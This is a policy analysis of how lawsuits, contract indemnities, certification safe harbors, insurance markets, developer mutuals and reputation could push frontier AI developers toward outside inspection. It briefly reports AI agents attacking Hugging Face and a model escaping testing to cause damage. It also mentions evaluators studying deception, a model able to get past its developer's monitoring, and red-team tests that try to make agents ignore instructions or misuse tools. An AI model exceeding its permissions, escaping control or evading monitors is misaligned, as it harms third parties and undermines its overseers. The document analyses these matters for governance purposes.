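OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. In October it set up a council of eight outside experts on well-being, who advise the company but don't inspect it. It launched ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter guardrails, in August 2026, two months after Florida sued. The timing suggests that litigation sped up these changes, although OpenAI was also facing bad publicity and new legislation. Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It also promised to fund a nonprofit safety laboratory, which would do research but not audit the company.

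Neither these changes nor Anthropic's copyright settlement gave an outsider the right to examine a model and publish the results. An audit of Anthropic's training data might have found the pirated books, but METR's capability tests would not have. OpenAI's main step toward outside inspection, its pilot with embedded evaluators, came after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The evaluators are studying deception and similar behavior, which has little to do with the claims in these suits.

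Regulators can require outside reviews as part of a settlement. In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to have an independent assessor review its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The reviews were not very thorough. In 2017 the assessor, PwC, judged the company's controls effective, although Facebook had learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for information about consumer protection, privacy, and product safety and security. If that investigation led to an order, the agency could require a similar review, but it would need to choose the assessor and the scope more carefully than it did with Facebook.

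### How contracts move the losses

When a business customer suffers a loss, its contract with the developer usually determines who bears it. Developers typically cap what they will pay, often at about a year's fees. They may also give an indemnity, a promise to pay the customer's losses from certain claims.

Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $2 million a year, and an agent's mistake leads the bank's own customers to sue it for $50 million. If the contract caps Anthropic's liability at one year's fees, the bank bears $48 million. If Anthropic has given an uncapped indemnity for such claims, it bears all $50 million and has a much stronger reason to look for the fault beforehand.

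Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. In the AI industry, such indemnities most commonly cover copyright claims, so they encourage the developer to check whether a model copies protected text, but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic's commercial terms also require customers to indemnify it in some circumstances, according to ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*.

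Anthropic has warned investors that the contractual caps on its liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do. A stranger whose data an agent deletes has not signed the contract, so they can sue the developer for the full loss. Weil and Arnold therefore want liability rules to focus on harm to outsiders, and would let companies divide other losses as they like.

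They also see a role for independent evaluations in the negotiations. A bank that can read an evaluator's report knows better what it risks by accepting a liability cap, and can ask for a lower price or a higher cap if the report is bad. But in Tsoy's model, where buyers already know how safe the product is, moving liability from customers to the developer only raised the developer's fee. Shifting liability is most likely to improve safety when it puts the loss on the party that can prevent it and the other party can't check how well that party is preventing it.

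### Trading inspection for legal protection

Several proposals would limit the liability of developers that accept inspection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part, met a private body's standards and passed its yearly audits would gain a safe harbor from injury claims over other people's misuse of their models.

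The protection would lapse if a developer behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and legislators could remove or weaken it for very large harms, such as those above $500 million. It would also not cover a model that escaped from testing and did damage by itself, so OpenAI would have had no protection for its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

A safe harbor's appeal to a developer depends on how much the developer expects to lose in court without it. If certification cost $100 million a year, a developer that expected $300 million a year in misuse claims would gain $200 million by joining. If judges seldom held developers responsible for their users' crimes, and the developer expected only $50 million in claims, it would stay out. A safe harbor therefore needs a serious threat of liability to work, and the present threat may be too uncertain to draw developers in.

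Weil and Arnold object that a safe harbor removes the reason to do anything the standard doesn't require. Suppose a $10 million filter would prevent $40 million in misuse losses. A developer that had to pay those losses would install the filter, but a certified developer would save money by leaving it out until the private body that certified it changed its rules. Ball answers that certification would demand more care than the law does now, and that competing private bodies could update their standards faster than a government agency. The objection is stronger for AI than for an established industry, because the people writing the standards don't yet know which precautions work. It would be safer to let certification count as evidence of care and leave juries free to find that a certified company was still negligent.

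Legislators have taken up the idea in different forms, usually calling the private certifiers "independent verification organizations." The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main efforts.

| Where | What it does or would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 813 | Shield developers from injury claims if they meet the standards of a body accredited by the state attorney general | Failed in the 2026 session |
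| Connecticut | Let a state department approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it | Enacted in spring 2026 as a pilot lasting several years |
| Virginia | Have a state commission study the model | Study ordered |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

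Connecticut's design comes closest to treating certification as evidence. The federal bill depends less on developers' incentives because it would require them to hire a verifier whether or not doing so helped them in court.

The Institute for Law & AI emphasizes that under all these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, as bond issuers do with rating agencies, and could switch to more lenient ones. The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk would lose money by underestimating it.

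Ball anticipates a race to the bottom among verifiers, so his scheme would let the government revoke a careless verifier's license. Every developer that relied on that verifier would then lose its protection from lawsuits, which gives developers a reason to avoid verifiers that seem too lenient. But officials might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits at once, so a lenient verifier with important clients could expect to keep its license.

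A simpler fix is to take the choice of verifier away from developers. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI, which has far fewer companies and qualified auditors, but an outside body could still choose and pay the verifiers.

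### Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions

OpenAI responded to the eight states by calling its protections for young people "industry-leading" and offering to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic asked in November for mandatory checks on AI. Both companies have a commercial reason to prefer rules that bind everyone, because a developer that pays for evaluations and delays its releases loses less business if its rivals have to do the same.

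AI developers can support rules requiring independent assessment and still contest every claim against them. Mandatory assessments would give the people suing them better evidence, but would not settle who pays the victims. Weil and Arnold use fossil fuels to explain why they want liability as well as independent assessment. The science of climate change has been reasonably clear for decades, yet companies kept selling coal and oil because most of the damage fell on other people.

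## Insurers: what they cover and what they ask in return

A company that fears lawsuits can pay an insurer to bear part of the losses. The insurer then loses money if the company is careless, so it has a reason to check the company's precautions. It can ask for an inspection before it agrees to provide cover, whereas a court usually looks at precautions only after someone has been hurt. But many American insurers spent 2026 securing the right to exclude AI from their policies.

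### How an insurer changes behavior

Insurers assess a risk before deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions, a process they call underwriting. An insurer can influence a customer in four ways. It can charge careful customers less. It can set conditions, such as a working fire alarm, and refuse to pay a claim if the customer ignored them. It can inspect the customer or require a specialist's inspection. Or it can refuse to sell a policy, which may shut down a business whose lenders or clients insist on insurance.

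All of these have worked in other industries. Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* how the first American fire insurance mutual, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick and spread fire-prevention practices. In the twentieth century, car insurers paid for an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and its ratings have shaped car design for decades.

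Insurance also weakens customers' incentive to take care, which economists call "moral hazard." Suppose a retailer's AI agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. Independent testing would cost $500,000 a year and halve that chance, saving an average of $1 million a year. An uninsured retailer should buy the testing. But if a policy covers the whole loss and the premium is the same with or without testing, the retailer should skip it, because the saving would go to the insurer.

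The insurer can restore the incentive by taking $700,000 off the premium of a retailer that tests. The retailer gains $200,000 and the insurer gains $300,000. The insurer can instead set a deductible, which is the first part of any loss and is paid by the retailer. But testing lowers the chance of a loss by only two percentage points, so the deductible would have to exceed $25 million, or half the loss, before the retailer found testing worthwhile, and few customers would want such a policy.

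The discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the retailer did the testing and did it well. Insurers employ few people who could judge that, so they would have to rely on outside evaluators. Insurance could therefore create a market for external oversight, provided that insurers cover AI.

### Exclusions spread

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. A policy against software errors might have paid for a chatbot's mistake because nothing in it excluded such mistakes. Insurers call this "silent" cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, they are replacing it with explicit terms, which exclude AI more often than they cover it.

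The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it made three optional exclusions for generative AI available:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, from a general liability policy when they arise from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
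- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

ISO's forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The exclusions could therefore spread widely, though the figure doesn't show how many policies contain them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurance groups, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI. Most of the groups used ISO's wording, and the regulators have approved over 80% of the requests.

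Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions they have permission to use. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. Each state regulator sees only its own filings, so nobody knows how much cover American businesses have lost.

W.R. Berkley, another large insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion that rules out claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a client sues an architect over a leaking roof and wrongly alleges that the architect used a chatbot for the calculations. Under this wording, the insurer could refuse to pay because of the allegation alone. PYMNTS reports that Berkley has introduced such exclusions in policies that protect directors and officers and policies that cover professional mistakes.

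More exclusions are probably coming. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting some for AI agents. Allen also points out that some older cyber policies cover the acts of a "user". If that word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not pay for damage caused by an AI agent acting on its own.

Allen also reproduces a chart of 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded". This count overstates the gap in coverage, because nobody expects a policy on employment disputes to pay for a patent claim, and a similar chart for fire or theft would also show many exclusions. The number of filings is better evidence that insurers are pulling back from covering AI.

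A refusal to insure can make a company safer if the company knows what it must do to get cover. A landlord who can't insure a building without sprinklers will install them. But these exclusions apply equally to careful and careless companies, so testing an AI system doesn't restore cover. The exclusions do reduce moral hazard, because a company that must pay for its own losses has more reason to avoid them. A deployer might then look for an independently assessed model, as Brundage and colleagues hoped, or it might just use less AI.

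Legal scholars disagree about how long this will last. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Policies that don't mention AI already cover some claims, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which started small and became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Allen accepts the comparison but argues that the roughly 20 years cyber insurance took to mature is far too long for a technology that businesses are adopting now. CSIS produced Allen's paper with money from Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed independent verifiers, which the paper recommends. The paper's figures on filings don't depend on that recommendation.

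### The specialist insurers

A few insurers have gone the other way and now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. The table draws on Allen.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armilla | AI that underperforms, makes things up or breaks regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, which must pass AIUC's own standard |
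| Munich Re | AI whose accuracy falls below an agreed level | Insurer and customer agree on the measure in advance |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large companies that use it |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

CFC, a British specialist in cyber insurance, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley, a rival, now ask customers how they manage AI before covering them.

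In a 2025 survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for this cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that explicitly included generative AI. The Geneva Association, a research body that insurers fund, ran the survey, and respondents were not committing to buy anything. Still, customers have bought such policies, whereas most of the demand for independent assessment has not led to purchases.

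These policies are small, and nearly all cover deployers and application makers. They also tend to cover risks the insurer can measure. Munich Re can check how often a mortgage-screening tool is wrong, because the lender eventually learns which loans defaulted. It has no comparable way to measure how often a frontier model would help someone attack a power grid.

The companies that sell the policies may also have less at stake than they appear to. Armilla, for instance, chooses customers and sets terms on behalf of larger insurers, which supply the money. Such a seller may earn more in the short run by accepting more customers, while the insurers bear most of the losses. The insurers can end the arrangement if claims mount, but poor checks by the seller may take years to show up in claims.

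### AIUC-1, a standard tied to a policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, provides the clearest link so far between outside testing and insurance. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and insures only companies that meet it.

The standard has dozens of requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Some apply to the company, which must, for example, have a plan for responding when an agent fails. Others apply to the agent, and testers check these by trying to make it reveal private data, ignore its instructions, invent facts or use a tool it has no permission to use. An accredited auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company qualifies. The first accredited auditor was the accounting and security firm Schellman.

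A company must repeat the technical tests every quarter to keep its certificate, and AIUC revises the standard every quarter. An agent that passed in January may be running on a different model by June, and attackers will have found new techniques, so a yearly audit would miss many such changes.

The certified firms include UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. ElevenLabs took out a policy in February 2026 after its agents had gone through thousands of simulated attacks. If one of these agents gives a caller false information and the caller sues, the insurer may have to pay. The insurer therefore has a reason to care whether the tests were realistic, whereas bond rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated.

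The arrangement passes one of the earlier tests for a commercial force, because it has produced payments and contracts. It does less well at reaching frontier developers. AIUC-1 certifies agents that companies deploy. It does not examine how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the underlying model, or what either company does with models it keeps for internal use. The standard does address cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but a company that builds on another developer's model can cite that developer's safeguards without having to show that they work in every case.

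This could change if insurers found that agents built on one developer's models caused more claims. They could then charge that developer's customers more, and the developer would lose sales. But the claims would mostly concern leaked data and wrong answers. Insurers would learn little from them about the developer's safeguards against biological weapons, which could be poor for years without leading to a claim.

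Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million on the premise that lack of trust, more than lack of ability, holds back the use of AI. AIUC is also close to Anthropic. One of its founders, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in it. These ties matter little for a policy covering a voice agent, but they would matter a good deal if AIUC ever had to judge Anthropic.

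### Why frontier developers are hard to insure

Frontier developers hold ordinary insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the relevant policies, which cover professional errors in technology, general liability and cyber incidents. Business customers practically require the last two before buying. Brokers generally expected these policies to pay for the small accidents seen so far, although the new exclusions may change that. The policies almost certainly exclude war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single error, however many people sue over it.

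Insurers offer little cover for larger losses. According to Allen, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. That equals about eight days of the company's 2025 revenue. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers have not yet committed enough money to cover developers of frontier models.

Anthropic was therefore going beyond the usual caution of a prospectus when it warned that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, a warning Nolan also reports. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its existing policies may not give it "sufficient coverage".

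Besides the size of a possible catastrophe, insurers have to consider whether many customers could lose money at once. They can cover large totals when losses are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer should expect about 10 claims a year and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so reserves of $200 million would nearly always be enough. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model and that a single flaw, with a 1% chance a year of appearing, would hit them all. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but in a bad year the insurer owes $10 billion, so it needs 50 times the reserves.

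Insurers also lack information about the models they are asked to cover. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to the strongest ones and partly because models now score near the maximum on many public tests. Allen treats this lack of information as the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. A developer could help by giving insurers an evaluator's full report, and might get more cover in return.

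But a frontier developer would gain little from admitting evaluators in return for cheaper insurance. Suppose an insurer charges $15 million a year for $300 million of cover (5% of the limit) and offers to halve the price for a developer that admits evaluators. The discount would be worth $7.5 million a year, whereas the hypothetical developer with $10 billion in revenue, described earlier, lost $350 million a year to delay and disclosure. An insurer's refusal to provide cover wouldn't put much pressure on such a company either. Anthropic's $131 billion in funds is more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover.

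Developers with this much money can insure themselves. Anthropic paid at least part of its copyright settlement from its own funds, and is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Allen reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have explored setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for years. A captive can save tax and spread the cost of a loss over time. But unless it passes some of the risk to other insurers, it puts no outsider's money at risk and so gives no outsider a reason to inspect the parent company.

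Insurance for directors and officers may give insurers more leverage than its size suggests. It protects the people who run a company when shareholders or regulators sue them, and able people may decline to join a board without it. According to Sellers, Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that this cover has become more expensive. An insurer could reasonably ask whether the board had seen an outside assessment of the company's models, though there is no public sign yet that any insurer has made this a condition of cover.

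### The lesson from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it disappointed many of its early supporters. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand it. The experts hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, reward companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could.

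The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that it did little for security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Since insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security therefore paid about the same premium as before.

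Insurers also had poor data, because victims often kept attacks secret and attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

Some of the causes had little to do with technology. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light. An insurer that sent in engineers would lose business to competitors that only sent a form. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provided sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the record. Insurers then lacked the information they needed to price the next policy.

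Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern, except for narrow risks with plenty of data, such as crashes of self-driving cars. They recommend that governments act early to require companies to report incidents and test their systems, rather than wait for insurers to require it.

Cristian Trout gives the most developed answer. He is a research fellow at AIUC, which profits if insurers take on a larger role in AI, though he completed the underlying research before he joined and AIUC did not pay for it. In his 2025 article, he agrees with much of the history but argues that insurance can still reduce harm when two conditions hold. First, the insured companies must already be taking too little care, for a reason an insurer could correct. Second, the insurer must reduce losses by more than the moral hazard from its policy increases them.

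Trout finds that frontier developers easily meet the first condition. They are racing for a market that may have only a few winners. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while rivals learn much of what it finds. An accident at one would damage the reputation of all, yet each would rather let the others pay to prevent it. Young companies also tend to be overconfident. Suppose five developers estimate the chance that a new kind of model will cause a disaster, and their estimates run from 0.5% to 4%. The developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate is probably too low. An insurer that covered all five would use an estimate closer to the average.

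He thinks the judgment-proof problem matters less for the largest developers than these other distortions, and that insurers could do little about it anyway. The most cover any one company can buy appears to be about $20 billion, which adds little to the funds of a company that already has $131 billion.

The second condition is harder to meet. Whether it holds depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how much insurers compete. Trout concludes that insurance adds most for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because the market already punishes a company whose product fails its own customers. But the policies now on sale, including his employer's, mainly cover the failures for which he thinks insurance adds least.

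Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem. Many now scan customers' systems continuously from outside, and they have agreed on some measures that every customer must adopt, including multi-factor authentication. Insurers could similarly test AI models by attacking them, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to its limits. He also argues that even crude premiums help, because a premium that rises with a developer's size makes expansion more expensive and slows the industry's race somewhat.

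Anyone with an account can attack a model that is on sale, so an insurer could scan these models and rank developers by how well their safeguards hold up. But scanning can't show what a model does inside the company or whether managers overruled a warning. To learn either, an insurer would need something like the access that METR has at Anthropic.

The argument about crude premiums does not extend to external oversight. If two developers of the same size pay the same premium, the one that admits evaluators gets no reward. Premiums would have to depend on what the evaluators found, and the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers competing for customers will be slow to insist on that. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument as long as several insurers compete for a few rich customers who don't need them. Trout largely accepts this, which is why he proposes a different kind of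 insurer.

### Compulsory insurance and a mutual

Compulsory insurance would stop developers from avoiding an insurer's questions by covering their own losses. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for compulsory liability insurance modeled on the nuclear power industry's. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that compulsory cover would keep assessors honest, as it has with the crash ratings that car insurers pay for.

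An insurance mandate that required a little cover for every kind of loss would mostly produce policies for minor accidents, and competing insurers would ask few questions. Trout prefers a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophes, requires a lot of cover and bars developers from using a captive insurer that they own alone. The effect of a mandate would also depend on liability law, because an insurer has no reason to prevent a loss that its customer can't be made to pay for. Weil and Arnold point out that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless courts can hold them liable.

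The insurer in Trout's plan would ideally be a mutual, jointly owned by the frontier developers it insures. They would pay premiums according to their risk and cover one another's losses. Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that such an insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research. Dattani and Kvist are founders of AIUC. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, also lists a developers' mutual among its options for catastrophic risk.

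An example shows how a mutual could help and where it could fail. Five developers agree that each will pay the first $500 million of any accident it causes and that they will share the rest equally, up to a total of $20 billion. One of them then causes $10.5 billion of damage. It pays the first $500 million plus a $2 billion share of the rest, and the other four each pay $2 billion for damage they did not cause.

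The other four developers have a strong reason to want inspectors in their rival's offices. If the accident had a 1% chance each year and inspections would halve it, the four would together save an average of $40 million a year, enough to pay for a good team. But the developer at fault pays only $2.5 billion, instead of the $10.5 billion it would have paid without the mutual, so its own financial reason to be careful shrinks by about three-quarters. If the inspectors are weak, or the mutual can't raise a bad member's premium, the arrangement makes an accident more likely.

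The safest developer may not want to join a mutual, because unless premiums closely follow risk, it would be paying for its rivals' carelessness. This is the adverse selection problem Akerlof described. Developers might also fear that inspectors would carry secrets from one company to another. Trout thinks competition law would be less of an obstacle, since a 1945 federal law exempts much of the insurance business from it, though a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer. If developers won't form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government require them to carry catastrophe cover and require insurers to offer it through a shared pool.

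### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own in the 1950s, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Under the system that grew out of it, each plant's operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators pay into a second layer afterward, and the government backs both. Because such an accident at one plant costs every operator money, they all have a reason to watch one another.

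Insurers seem to have judged the danger of nuclear accidents better than the government did. By the 1970s, according to Trout, they put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, while the estimate in the latest government study was 1 in 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implied one incident every four years and the government's implied one every 200. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, although they had little data, but they did have money at risk. This one success doesn't prove they would do as well with AI, where nobody agrees even on how a catastrophe would begin.

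Allen doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one specialized regulator, whereas thousands of companies use AI models in many different ways. This objection is serious for a scheme that covers deployers, but weaker for one that covers only frontier developers, since there are fewer of them than there are nuclear plants. The larger difference is that nuclear insurers work alongside federal inspectors who can shut a plant down, while an AI mutual would have no comparable regulator to work with.

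The division of insurance in the nuclear industry also weakens the case for a mutual. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the operators' own plants and the cost of outages. A separate pool of ordinary insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public. Operators have an obvious interest in protecting their own reactors, but a mutual of frontier developers would cover harm to third parties, and its members might all prefer lower premiums to stricter inspections.

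A mutual would also have no financial incentive to prevent losses above its limit. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, whose 37 contributors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketched a scheme with about $500 million of private cover for each developer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. AIUC has estimated the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The pool would pay for a fraction of that, but the mutual's inspectors would still be protecting tens of billions of dollars, far more than any insurer has at stake now.

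Investors could take on some of the remaining risk through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes. Buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If investors thought a developer had a 3% chance of causing the disaster in a given year, they would want about $30 million a year in extra interest on a $1 billion bond. A credible outside assessment that persuaded them the chance was 1% would save the developer about $20 million a year. That is more than it could save on the policy in the earlier example, but much less than thorough inspection might cost.

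Even a successful mutual insurer for AI developers might tell the public very little. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect and rate one another's plants, and their mutual uses the ratings to set premiums. The ratings are confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly to the inspectors. An AI mutual that copied this would give outside inspectors deep access to developers, but customers, courts and voters would not see the findings.

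## Reputation with users and investors

An inspector's findings do little for a developer's reputation if they stay confidential, because reputation depends on what people outside the company know. Good conduct also brings a reputational benefit only if people notice it, care about it and can take their business elsewhere.

Suppose a developer with 40 million subscribers, each paying $240 a year, stops working with its outside evaluators. If 40% of subscribers hear about it, 20% of those want to leave because of it, and 30% of those find a suitable rival, then 2.4% cancel and the developer loses about $230 million a year. If only 5% of subscribers hear about it, the developer loses about $29 million a year.

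Few people are likely to notice a change in external oversight. Users may share a screenshot of a chatbot insulting someone, but they see no difference when a developer cuts an evaluator's visit from six weeks to two. Investors pay closer attention because it is their job, but they care mainly about how the news affects the value of their shares.

### Visible and verified safety

A developer can look careful without letting outsiders check its claims. Visible safety is what the company shows the public, such as a policy, a report on a new model or a chief executive's essay about catastrophe. It becomes verified safety when outsiders confirm those claims after seeing enough evidence that they could have found them false.

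Appearing safe costs a developer much less than submitting to external oversight. A small team can write a safety report, and the company chooses the tests, the wording and the publication date. It can also leave out results it dislikes and keep its training methods from outsiders. Suppose a report costs $5 million and a year of embedded evaluation costs $100 million, but each would keep the same number of subscribers from leaving. A developer concerned only with its reputation would publish the report and forgo the evaluation.

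Someone who read only Anthropic's own risk report on automated research would be more reassured than someone who also read METR's critical review.

Warnings about danger can even help sales. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", promoting its products as frighteningly powerful. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. A company can make such an offer sincerely while giving up very little unless the conditions are met.

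### What users did after bad news

The clearest consumer reaction came at the end of February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI made a deal. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the previous day. New downloads fell 13% that day. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store.

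These large percentage increases can still involve a small share of users. If 0.1% of users delete an app on a normal day, a 295% increase raises that share to just under 0.4%. Another analytics firm, Similarweb, estimated that about 11 million people used Claude's mobile apps on March 2, nearly three times as many as at the start of the year, while about 250 million used ChatGPT's. Some of Claude's growth came before the dispute, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl.

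The estimates cover days and weeks, so they can't show how many of the new users stayed. They also don't show how many of the people who deleted ChatGPT had been paying for it, or how many later reinstalled it. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly over the following months, but most of it comes from businesses, so it is a poor measure of a consumer protest.

The protest met every condition for a reputational penalty, because the dispute was front-page news, it concerned surveillance and killing, and users could easily switch to a free rival. Anthropic made switching even easier with a tool for importing a user's saved memories from another chatbot. But people were rewarding a public refusal, which they could judge from the news. A dispute over whether METR may read a developer's internal messages would probably lead far fewer of them to switch.

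The lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users had no comparable effect on its number of users. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued, then 800 million in October and 900 million in February 2026, and the total has kept growing. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the lawsuits, and some parents may have kept it while restricting how their children used it.

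Safety rankings could make it easier for users and investors to notice how AI companies behave. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. A panel of experts grades each company, largely on public information and the company's answers to a survey, so the grades reflect publicly visible safety practices more than verified ones. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers got grades in the D range.

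No one appears to have published evidence that these grades affect sales. Anthropic grew rapidly while it held the top grade, but its programming tools were also succeeding at the time. American companies have adopted Chinese models whose developers scored near the bottom.

Restaurant hygiene grades have affected revenue, but under more favorable conditions. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after Los Angeles County began making restaurants post their grades in 1998, revenue rose nearly 6% at restaurants with an A and fell about 1% at those with a C. The grades were based on kitchen inspections, diners saw them at the door, and the diners were the ones who would get sick. The AI index has none of these advantages. An app store could display a developer's grade beside the download button, but that wouldn't change who bears the severe risks.

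### What changes when a developer sells shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. To sell shares to the public, it had to file a registration statement, called an S-1, describing its business and the main risks to it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an important statement in it that was false or misleading, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

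The State of AI, a news site, argues that this makes the filing different from Anthropic's earlier warnings. Existential risk had been an easy subject for the company and a useful part of its brand, but in the filing its managers were describing risk to buyers who could hold them liable. Legal liability does discourage a company from understating a danger, but it is less effective against overstatement, because companies rarely get sued for warning too much. It also doesn't oblige the company to reduce the danger or let anyone measure it.

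External evaluators can increase a developer's liability for misleading investors. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when Cambridge Analytica had already obtained the data. Similarly, if an evaluator finds that a model can get past its developer's monitoring, the developer can't safely keep telling investors that this "could" happen. Shareholders might then learn some of what the evaluator found, but the company's lawyers would also have a new reason to prefer fewer evaluations.

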